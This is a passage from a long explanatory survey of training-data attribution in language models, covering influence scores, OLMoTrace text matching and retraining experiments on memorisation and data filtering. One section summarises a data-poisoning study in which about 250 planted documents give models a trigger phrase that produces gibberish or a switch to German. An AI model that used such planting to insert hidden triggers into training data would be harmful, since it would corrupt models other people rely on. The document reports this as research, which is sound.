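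The best results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of the top ten had the property, but for reflexives only 30% did. For facts, the best figures were 35% with a general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query, found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other targets.

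Many top sentences without the target property were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Among the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The model may therefore have learned from indirect evidence, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the scores were wrong.

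The retraining results support this for facts. The model trained on the full Wikipedia corpus correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus covered well. The researchers then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of these facts, along with many that mentioned only one. The model retrained on the filtered corpus failed on 261 of the facts but still got about 400 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, but some of the correct answers also seem to be guesses based on related text.

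Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points overall, or about 103 facts, so the filtered model must have correctly answered around 158 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained with only one seed, so some of the 261 losses could also be chance differences between two runs.

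The properties studied were chosen because they seemed to depend on specific sentences rather than on interactions between many texts. Few-shot learning doesn't meet this condition. Influence scores only sometimes point to the expected source of a grammatical rule, and they are likely to be even harder to interpret for an ability with no expected source.

### Agreement between methods

If different methods identified the same texts, one might trust them more. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, covering seven base models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal states, text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent meaning) or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed to some extent, but methods of different kinds mostly did not. The rank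 correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. This worked well for plain gradients and influence functions, even though their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. They take this to mean that methods can agree on pairs while disagreeing on the full ranking.

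That interpretation is doubtful. Kendall's τ, one of the rank correlation measures used, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently, so τ is about 0.5 when they agree on 75% of pairs. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each test question, and this weight can be negative, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would pass it perfectly. Good predictions with an average correlation near zero could mean that the methods agree on some questions and reverse each other's order on others.

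In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of these documents recovered by two attribution methods fell, from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK. Facts were harder to trace when more documents repeated them, and this is a serious problem for tracing abilities that many texts support.

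They traced much of the failure to averaging over all the tokens in a document, since only a few tokens may contain the relevant information. The usual cross-entropy loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)].

Under the standard training loss, a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts only a hundredth as much as it would under the negative log-odds, even though that token may be the one that states the fact. In one test, the gradient dot product recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to the negative log-odds raised this to 35%, and also using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

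Changing the loss also helped when Yu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from a separate dataset of real facts and retrained. With TRAK, the resulting drop in accuracy rose from 8% to 40%. With EK-FAC, it rose from 30% to 46% when they made both changes. The rankings improved on this causal test, so some earlier failures probably came from avoidable design choices. But the best number of tokens varied between tasks, and it is unclear how to choose it without a known answer.

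No method was consistently best. Representation similarity, which had done very well in the tests by Li and colleagues, was poor at tracing the invented facts. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar result from another benchmark, DATE-LM, where the best method depended on the task.

### Judging scores by their use

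Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, propose judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose better training data. A list of influential documents applies only to the model it came from, so they want researchers to identify what those documents have in common and turn it into a rule for selecting new data. Researchers would then test the rule against methods that need less compute, giving each the same total budget and counting the compute used to calculate influence scores. They say their position fails if rules found through attribution don't beat the other methods on new corpora.

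In one experiment, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model sometimes produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores combined the influence of harmful passages with that of ordinary function words and isolated odd tokens. Suppressing small clusters of tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. It is unclear whether this would work on another corpus or beat a toxicity filter that takes little compute.

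A model may gain little from more examples of what it has already learned, so an example's past influence can differ from its future usefulness. Nishida and colleagues measured how far each example moved the weights towards their final values in 18 Pythia training runs. Literary texts contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later. An example's contribution also depended on which other examples were in the same batch.

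The proposal by Matlin and colleagues would give attribution a clear practical test that doesn't require every score to be accurate. It is less suited to finding where an existing ability came from because, as they acknowledge, a change to the training data can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

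## OLMoTrace: finding matching text in the training corpus

Influence methods compute a gradient for every text they score, which is why Ruis and colleagues used only a sample of the corpus. Searching for matching text takes far less computation. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMoTrace, which highlights phrases in an OLMo model's response that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

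For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the slowest steps took 4.46 seconds per response.

### How the search works

The speed comes from a sorted index called a suffix array, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built for corpora of trillions of tokens. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the index would look like this:

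| Row | Text from this position onwards | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat sat on the mat | 2 |
| 2 | mat | 6 |
| 3 | on the mat | 4 |
| 4 | sat on the mat | 3 |
| 5 | the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| 6 | the mat | 5 |

All occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows. "The", for example, is in rows 5 and 6. To find them, the program looks at the middle row, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats this on the remaining half. This takes about 40 steps for OLMo's corpus, and doubling the corpus would add one more step. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for 4.6 trillion tokens.

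The same lookup finds the longest match for a phrase that isn't in the corpus. "The cat slept" would belong between rows 5 and 6, so its longest match must be at the start of one of those two rows. Row 5 shares its first two words and row 6 shares only the first, so the longest match is "the cat".

OLMoTrace searches the training corpus for the longest match starting at each token of the response, running these searches in parallel, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For the response "the cat sat on a chair", it finds "the cat sat on", "cat sat on" and so on, and keeps only the first. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

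Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so the next step keeps the long and rare ones. OLMoTrace multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens. Four words that each make up 1% of the corpus have a product of one in 100 million. Two words that each make up 0.001% have a product of one in 10 billion, so the shorter match ranks higher. Ranking matches by length alone led to less relevant documents.

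OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and merges overlapping matches. It ranks the documents with BM25, the word-overlap formula, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as relevant. The ratings measured only whether a document was on the right topic, not whether the model had learned anything from it.

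### What Ai2 claims for a match

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence or citations for it. In *Meet OLMoTrace*, a newsletter article, the lead author describes the results as "associations". The article's test question was about Microsoft's 50th anniversary, but one match led to a document about the Soviet Union.

Some of Ai2's examples go further than this warning allows. *Going beyond open data*, Ai2's announcement of the tool, describes a response in which the model correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The expression 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210 appears several times in the training data, and Ai2 suggests that the model could easily have memorised it. That is possible, but a model that had learned the general formula would write the same thing. Asking for a value that does not appear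 in the corpus would be a better test.

In another example, a 13-billion-parameter model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in the fine-tuning examples, and Ai2 removed such dates from the fine-tuning data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model very plausibly learned the date from those examples, because the phrase is specific and little else would explain that month. Confirming this would require fine-tuning the model again without the examples that OLMoTrace suggests removing.

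### Support and cause

Two research communities use the word "attribution" differently, and *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names the two meanings. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports an output. The source may contain the same words, paraphrase them, or logically imply them, and it doesn't have to be in the training data. A contributive attribution identifies a training source that affected the model, judged by comparison with a model trained without it.

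One can make that comparison by measuring the change in loss, which is the leave-one-out effect, or by checking whether the output still means the same thing. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without some page outputs "at least 3,000 kilometres", the page contributed to the answer in the second sense. If it outputs "3,475,000 metres", the page didn't contribute in that sense, although removing the page may have changed the loss.

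Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborative attributions do not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. This is also true of OLMoTrace. It uses the prompt, the response and the corpus but never the model's weights, so it would find the same matches if a person had typed the response. It therefore can't measure what caused the response, however good the search is.

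Under their definitions, an exact match counts as corroboration, but this is weak support, because a page that calls a claim a myth may contain it word for word. This may be why Ai2 tells users to check each document's source before relying on it.

### Matches that the model did not need

A language model may use the phrase "one of the most important things to remember" in a response on almost any subject. OLMoTrace could find ten pages that contain this phrase, but a model trained without those pages would almost certainly still use it, because it could learn the phrase from thousands of others.

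A model can also reproduce a passage without a long match in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. They then searched the training data for 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half, and found 151,598 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. After they deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models from scratch, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word.

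When the researchers searched for the sources of some of these passages, they always found near-copies that the filter had missed. They then used a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage. About 1% of the passages survived this filter, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment while retraining OLMo-2-1B on OLMo's own corpus. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages without having seen them verbatim. A string search of the original corpus would have found an exact source for passages like these, although the model could complete them without it. But in the first experiment, the new models failed to complete at least 60% of the passages, so exact copies often seem to matter, at least as a group.

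### Causes that leave no match

Bordt and Pawelczyk also showed that training texts can teach a procedure without containing the answer. They replaced 0.09% of the training data with synthetic school maths problems. The new model did significantly better than the original OLMo-2-1B on new problems of the same kind, with a few examples in the prompt. It also did slightly better on problems that required more steps than any it had seen in training. It can't have copied a complete solution to these from the added texts, although a search might match individual steps.

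The same training run included nine other experiments, and the ten together changed 1.8% of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interactions between the experiments and found them negligible, so the maths problems very likely caused the improvement.

A model may reproduce a text exactly even when the training data contains no long match for it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each copy. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce the original text. The damaged copies clearly caused this, but a search for long phrases from the output would not find them.

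Copying code and renaming its variables creates a milder version of this problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces, which also occur in many unrelated files.

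### TrackStar and the test of one extra training step

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model to measure how often matching text and influential text differ for facts. Their influence method, TrackStar, covers the model's entire training corpus of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens), so the comparison doesn't depend on a small sample.

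TrackStar starts with the gradient of the loss on a passage and changes it in four steps:

1. It divides each entry by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so that a few large entries do not dominate.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. It multiplies these by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of average gradient products that stands in for the curvature. R is based partly on gradients from the test questions, which reduces the weight of features that all the questions share, such as their wording.
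4. It scales the result to length one, so that long passages with large gradients don't automatically score highly.

The influence score is the dot product of the resulting vectors for the passage and the test question. Because each vector includes R^(−1/2), the product contains R⁻¹, which has the same role as H⁻¹ in the influence function.

The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, a text embedding model that finds passages with similar meanings. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then the whole training corpus, checking how often a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten results.

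To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They called this a tail-patch and averaged the changes over the top ten passages.

| Method | Wikipedia: fact stated in top ten | Wikipedia: change in probability | Full corpus: fact stated in top ten | Full corpus: change in probability |
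|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was clearly better at finding passages that stated the fact, but in the full corpus, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%, less than TrackStar's selections. For the full corpus, another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact, and its errors were far too few to explain the gap.

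Some of the influential passages make sense as indirect evidence. When the model had to name the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. When it had to name the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about someone else named Alemayehu, which may have helped the model guess Ethiopia's capital. Other passages seem to be noise. When the model had to name the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was about a comics podcast. The passages TrackStar selected stated the facts more often as the models grew and trained for longer.

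The tail-patch favours gradient methods to some extent. With plain gradient descent, a small step of size η on passage z changes the loss on question q by about

−η ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ),

which is a gradient dot product, so the test measures something close to what these methods calculate. The advantage isn't automatic, however. Selecting passages from the full corpus by the dot product without scaling to length one raised the probability by only 0.04%. TRAK, the gradient method by Park and colleagues, even lowered it slightly on the Wikipedia sentences.

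A more serious limitation is that the test, like the PBRF, makes a small change to a finished model. Another page stating a fact the model can already recall may have little effect, even if the model could never have learned the fact without such pages. The results therefore show that finding a statement of a fact is a different task from finding text that changes the model's answer, but they don't show which passages the model needed to learn the fact.

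### Counting related text

Another approach compares a model's answers with how often related phrases occur in its corpus. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) did this mainly for the Pythia models in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They took pairs of phrases with similar meanings, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often both appeared in the same document. Dividing that count by the number of times the question phrase appears estimates how strongly the corpus links the two. If "red house" appeared 10,000 times and "casa roja" appeared in the same document 200 times, the estimate would be 0.02.

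They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases. For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 with the best phrase length and rose with model size. For a broad exam covering 57 subjects, it was weaker and fell as the models grew. For translation and school maths problems, they found no significant correlation. They concluded that the models rely more on memorisation for facts and more on generalisation for translation and reasoning.

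The maths result is hard to interpret because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which left little ability to trace. The trivia result is more convincing, but it comes from comparing different questions within one corpus. Facts stated on many pages are usually about well-known subjects, which many other pages discuss without stating the fact. Both kinds of page could help the model, and their numbers rise together. Separating their effects would require removing only the pages that state the fact and retraining. When Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar test, the retrained model still got most of the facts right.

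A lack of correlation doesn't mean the texts were unimportant either. Suppose a model learns how to translate by training on all the bilingual pages in its corpus, and can then translate rare phrases as well as common ones. The number of pages containing a pair of phrases would not predict how well the model translates it, but removing all the bilingual pages could destroy the ability. Lewontin made the same point about genes that everyone shares.

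Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their frequency results show only correlations. They therefore also estimated influence by summing gradient dot products over several checkpoints, using 50 documents per test example. Documents with both phrases had higher estimated influence than documents with only the answer phrase, and the estimated influence was greatest for trivia and smallest for translation. This agrees with the correlations, but it is another estimate from models trained on the full corpus and has the same limitations as other gradient scores.

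### Few-shot learning has no string to search for

A text search can only match what the model writes, which may not be what needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is the part one would most like to trace, but it has few matches partly because it takes fewer words than the reasoning.

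The problem is worse for few-shot learning. In the film-review example, the model's response is only the word "positive". OLMoTrace would find this word in a huge number of documents and show ten of them at random. The examples in the prompt would affect only the order of those ten, because OLMoTrace searches only for text that matches the response.

If the prompt labelled the good reviews "apple" and the bad ones "stone", the right answer for another good review would be "apple", and OLMoTrace would return pages containing that word. It would return the same kind of pages if the user had asked for the name of a fruit. None of them would explain how the model worked out what the label meant from the examples.

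The ability consists of a relation between the prompt and the answer, and the same relation can hold between completely different words. A corpus may contain many texts whose parts are related in a similar way, such as lists in which every item follows the same rule. Finding them requires a measure of how much the earlier part of a text helps a model predict the later part.

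## Removing one document, a few hundred, or a whole class

Text matches and influence scores can't replace retraining on different data. Researchers have retrained models after changing as little as one row of text and as much as about a twelfth of a corpus. The effect of a change seems to depend mainly on whether the model can learn the same thing from the remaining texts.

### One passage in one batch

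In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate (which scales the size of each weight update) reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch. The new row contained a 194-token test passage within a fixed context of about 800 other tokens.

One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964. Another, in the same style, was about an invented pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and a third was random characters. A fourth version of each run, the twin, kept the original row. Each version had eight seeds, for a total of 32 runs.

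The comparison only works if two runs with the same seed are identical until the new row arrives, so the training code had to give the same result every time. To check this, Speck and Shepard hashed all the weights after step 199, producing a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the weights changes. The four runs with the same seed had identical hashes, even on different machines, and the eight seeds had eight different hashes. Any later difference between two runs with the same seed therefore comes from the one row.

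Before training these models, the researchers registered one main comparison, whether the real passage and the invented one affected the loss barrier differently. They measured the barrier by mixing the weights of two trained models in 21 proportions and recording how far the loss rose above the straight line between the two models' own losses. A low barrier suggests that both models ended up in the same valley of the loss landscape. The registered secondary measure was the loss on held-out text. The other measurements, including how well the models predicted the passages themselves, were exploratory.

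The registered comparison found no difference. The two passages' barriers differed by 0.007, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.032 or more. The losses on held-out text differed by 0.0004, which was also within the noise. Speck and Shepard planned this as a test of true against false text, but after seeing the result they described it as a test of whether it matters that the corpus mentions the subject. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because Nicol's name occurs four times in the corpus and Harrington's never does.

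In the exploratory results, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better fifty steps after the new row than models that had trained on the other passage, with all eight seeds. The loss was lower by 0.039 for the pianist passage and 0.044 for the drummer passage, which makes each token about 4% more probable on average. At the end of training, neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

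There is good evidence that the effect of the passage about the pianist faded, because the experiment would probably have detected an effect of the original size, although a smaller one could have survived. For the drummer, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, almost twice the original effect. The effect of his passage may have faded too, but this result doesn't establish that.

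The weights, by contrast, grew further apart during training. The distance between an injected model and its twin was 1.4 after fifty steps, 220 by the middle of training and about 235 at the end, which is 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. The barrier between a model and its twin was only 3% of the barrier between different seeds, so the weights had moved a long way without the models becoming very different. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the prose did, so the final distance shows that something disturbed the run but not what the text was about.

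### What one run can show about others

For a given seed, the difference between a model and its twin is an exact causal effect with no seed noise, but only for that run. The early gain on the passages appeared with every seed, so it probably reflects a general effect of training on a text once. With only one pair of runs, a researcher could not tell how much of the final difference came from the passage's content and how much came from disturbing the run at all.

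Sharing a seed did not solve this problem, because the barrier results for two injected versions with the same seed were almost uncorrelated, so pairing them removed hardly any noise. Speck and Shepard also used one model size, one corpus, one injection step and one pair of fluent passages, and more seeds can't show whether other passages would behave the same way.

Some features of training are consistent across runs. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared how five pretraining runs learned the same examples. A typical example's learning curve in one run was closer to the same example's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples. One run can therefore show fairly well how a model comes to predict a particular text, but the learning curve doesn't show how that text affects the model's other behaviour.

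The effect of one text can also look quite different after one step, after fifty steps and at the end of training. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's OLMo run, the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model had trained on it, and the model then slowly forgot the batch.

### Memories of single examples

Memorisation should be the easiest behaviour to attribute, because the memorised example is the obvious candidate. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on image classifiers. They defined a training image's memorisation score as how much including it in the training set raises the probability that the network labels it correctly. If a network labels an odd photograph of a bobsled correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the photograph's score is 0.7.

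Leaving out each image in turn would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, much as a datamodel does.

In the same runs, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, about 3% of the test set, for which some training image raised the chance of a correct label by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had such a large effect. The training and test images usually looked alike, and the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. On MNIST, where each digit has thousands of similar examples, they found only 33 such test images out of 10,000.

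They then checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by removing all the training images in them and retraining, with 100 runs for each version. Accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the affected test images but by only 2.5 percentage points on the whole test set, and the affected images accounted for nearly all of that smaller drop. The damage was therefore specific to those images and not just the result of having less training data.

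This is strong evidence that single examples can matter, but mainly for unusual images with few substitutes. For the other 97% of ImageNet's test images, the search found no single training image with an effect this large. Removing the 32% of training images with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, but removing as many at random lowered it by 2.6, so most of the loss did not depend on which images were removed.

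### Memories in a finished language model

Training thousands of large language models to measure memorisation is not realistic, so *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* estimates it from saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. This requires knowing how well a model would have predicted a text if it had not trained on it, which cannot be observed directly. The paper estimates it using difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period.

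The treated group here consists of texts from one stretch of training, and the untreated group consists of held-out texts. With performance measured as the log-probability of a text, the estimate is

effect = (trained texts, after − before) − (held-out texts, after − before).

Suppose the average log-probability of some texts is −300 just before the model trains on them and −280 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for held-out texts rises from −310 to −295. The trained texts improved by 20 and the held-out texts by 15, so the estimated effect of training on those texts is 5. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 15, because it would include the 10-point lead the trained texts had before training on them began.

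The method assumes that, without training on the texts, the model would have improved by the same average amount on both groups. This is plausible for Pythia because its corpus was shuffled, and it is weaker than assuming the two groups are equally easy. Because the assumption is about averages and Pythia's checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, the method estimates the effect for a group of texts, not for any single text.

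Training on a group of texts had a larger immediate effect early on, roughly when the learning rate was high, but much of this effect then disappeared. On average, the remaining effect levelled off after about 25,000 steps, and for many groups it was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the corpus. The texts seen last had the strongest remaining effect. The researchers suspect that large updates overwrite earlier information, while the small updates near the end of training preserve more of it.

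Larger models memorised more and forgot less, and the smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern in a 410-million-weight model also predicted that in the 12-billion-weight model well. Speck and Shepard used a small model and inserted the passage early, at the peak learning rate, so these results make the fading they found less surprising. The same passage might have left a detectable trace if they had inserted it near the end of training.

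The Pythia estimates also describe particular models, whereas Feldman and Zhang averaged over thousands of networks and so described a training procedure. If someone asks why a released model can recite a page, averages over other runs can show that training on the page usually has this effect, but the run that produced the released model may have been unusual.

### A few hundred planted documents

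Researchers can also plant documents and look for a new behaviour, instead of removing documents and looking for a loss. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their planted documents taught a model to produce meaningless text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This is a habit rather than a memory, since the model responds to the phrase in new contexts without having to repeat any planted document.

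They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the corpus and trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

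Each model received 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger phrase. The prompts without it served as a control, since the models had to continue those normally. The test compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 counted as success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the trigger did not work.

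The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus. The 250 documents had similar effects on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on number when they continued training a Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its run. The planted examples taught that model to switch from English to German after the phrase. Further training on only clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

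This behaviour is easy to attribute because the rest of the corpus contains nothing like it. No text other than the planted documents would lead a model to react to the phrase, so researchers know how a model trained without them would behave. The effect is also far larger than the variation between seeds, so three runs per combination are enough, whereas measuring the effect of a typical document might require thousands.

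Even so, the effect can't be attributed to individual planted documents, as with the 1,000 interchangeable texts in the earlier threshold example. Removing any one of 500 planted documents from the training data would probably change very little, because the threshold under these training conditions is between 100 and 250.

The German example also shows a limit of attribution by planting, which can identify the source of a cue without identifying the source of the underlying ability. The planted texts explain why the model switches language after the phrase, but probably not how it can write German, which it very likely learned from other parts of its corpus.

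### Removing hazardous biology

Removing a whole class of texts requires a way to find them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on such topics. Their stronger filter deleted every training document with two or more of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used a trained classifier in the final stage to restore documents that contained the terms but seemed harmless.

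They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. To give every model the same amount of training, 550 billion tokens, they showed the filtered models some of the remaining documents more than once.

The main test, WMDP-Bio, has four-option multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model was trained only until it passed 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and clearly worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version.

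The models kept most other knowledge, with no apparent overall decline in tests of non-biological subjects, common sense and reading. The researchers did not compare them with a model that had lost a random 8% of its documents, which would have been the most direct control. But a general shortage of data would have lowered these scores too, so the missing biology documents are by far the most likely cause.

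A poor test score can also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. A little further training helps distinguish the two cases, because it often restores suppressed knowledge. After training on unrelated Wikipedia text, models that had been taught to suppress the knowledge quickly recovered it, while the filtered models did not. The filtered models also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of training on relevant biology papers. This is good evidence that they had never learned most of the missing knowledge.

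Still, the filter removed about a twelfth of the corpus, including many harmless documents, so the experiment traces the knowledge to that portion but not to particular texts within it. Test scores can also change for reasons other than knowledge. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, the scores often rose, perhaps because familiarity with the subject made guessing easier.

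### Removing medical tokens

Documents are sometimes too large a unit to remove. A page about farming may contain two sentences about disease, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English pages. They therefore compared filtering documents with filtering tokens, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the nearest subject to keep.

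They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, based on the text on both sides of it. One method, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, removal, replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either. For each method, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared them with models trained on the complete text.

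To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, it would need about 1/30 of that model's compute if the filter removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 if the filter removed tokens. By this measure, filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The second figure, 7,000 times, is probably an extrapolation. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, as is usual, the largest model in the series used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. The methods rank in the same order either way. A separate test with 521-million-weight models varied the strictness of both filters, and token filtering reduced performance in biology less for the same loss of performance in medicine.

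The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their answers to health questions were often irrelevant or false. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology, which is a useful control because it is the subject closest to medicine. Scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects did not change noticeably.

Some medical distinctions also survived filtering. A simple classifier could use the filtered models' internal states to separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently identify unfamiliar text as medical despite having learned little about medicine.

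Rathi and Radford point out that their filter selects text that contains medical knowledge, which may differ from the text that teaches it. Some influential tokens may not look medical. Filtering caused a large loss of medical knowledge, so the two sets overlap enough for the filter to work, but as with hazardous biology, this does not show how much each text contributed.

### Habits with many sources

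Filtering works less well on some general habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies that filtered toxic and harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits the experiment by Matlin and colleagues, in which removing the most influential documents did little to reduce toxicity.

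The traceable cases all involve something that few other texts can teach. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words and grammar it learned elsewhere, but it can't work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment that way. The distinction between habits and knowledge can't fully explain which cases are traceable, because the reaction to a planted phrase is a habit too, and its source is easy to identify.

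### Abilities with no class to remove

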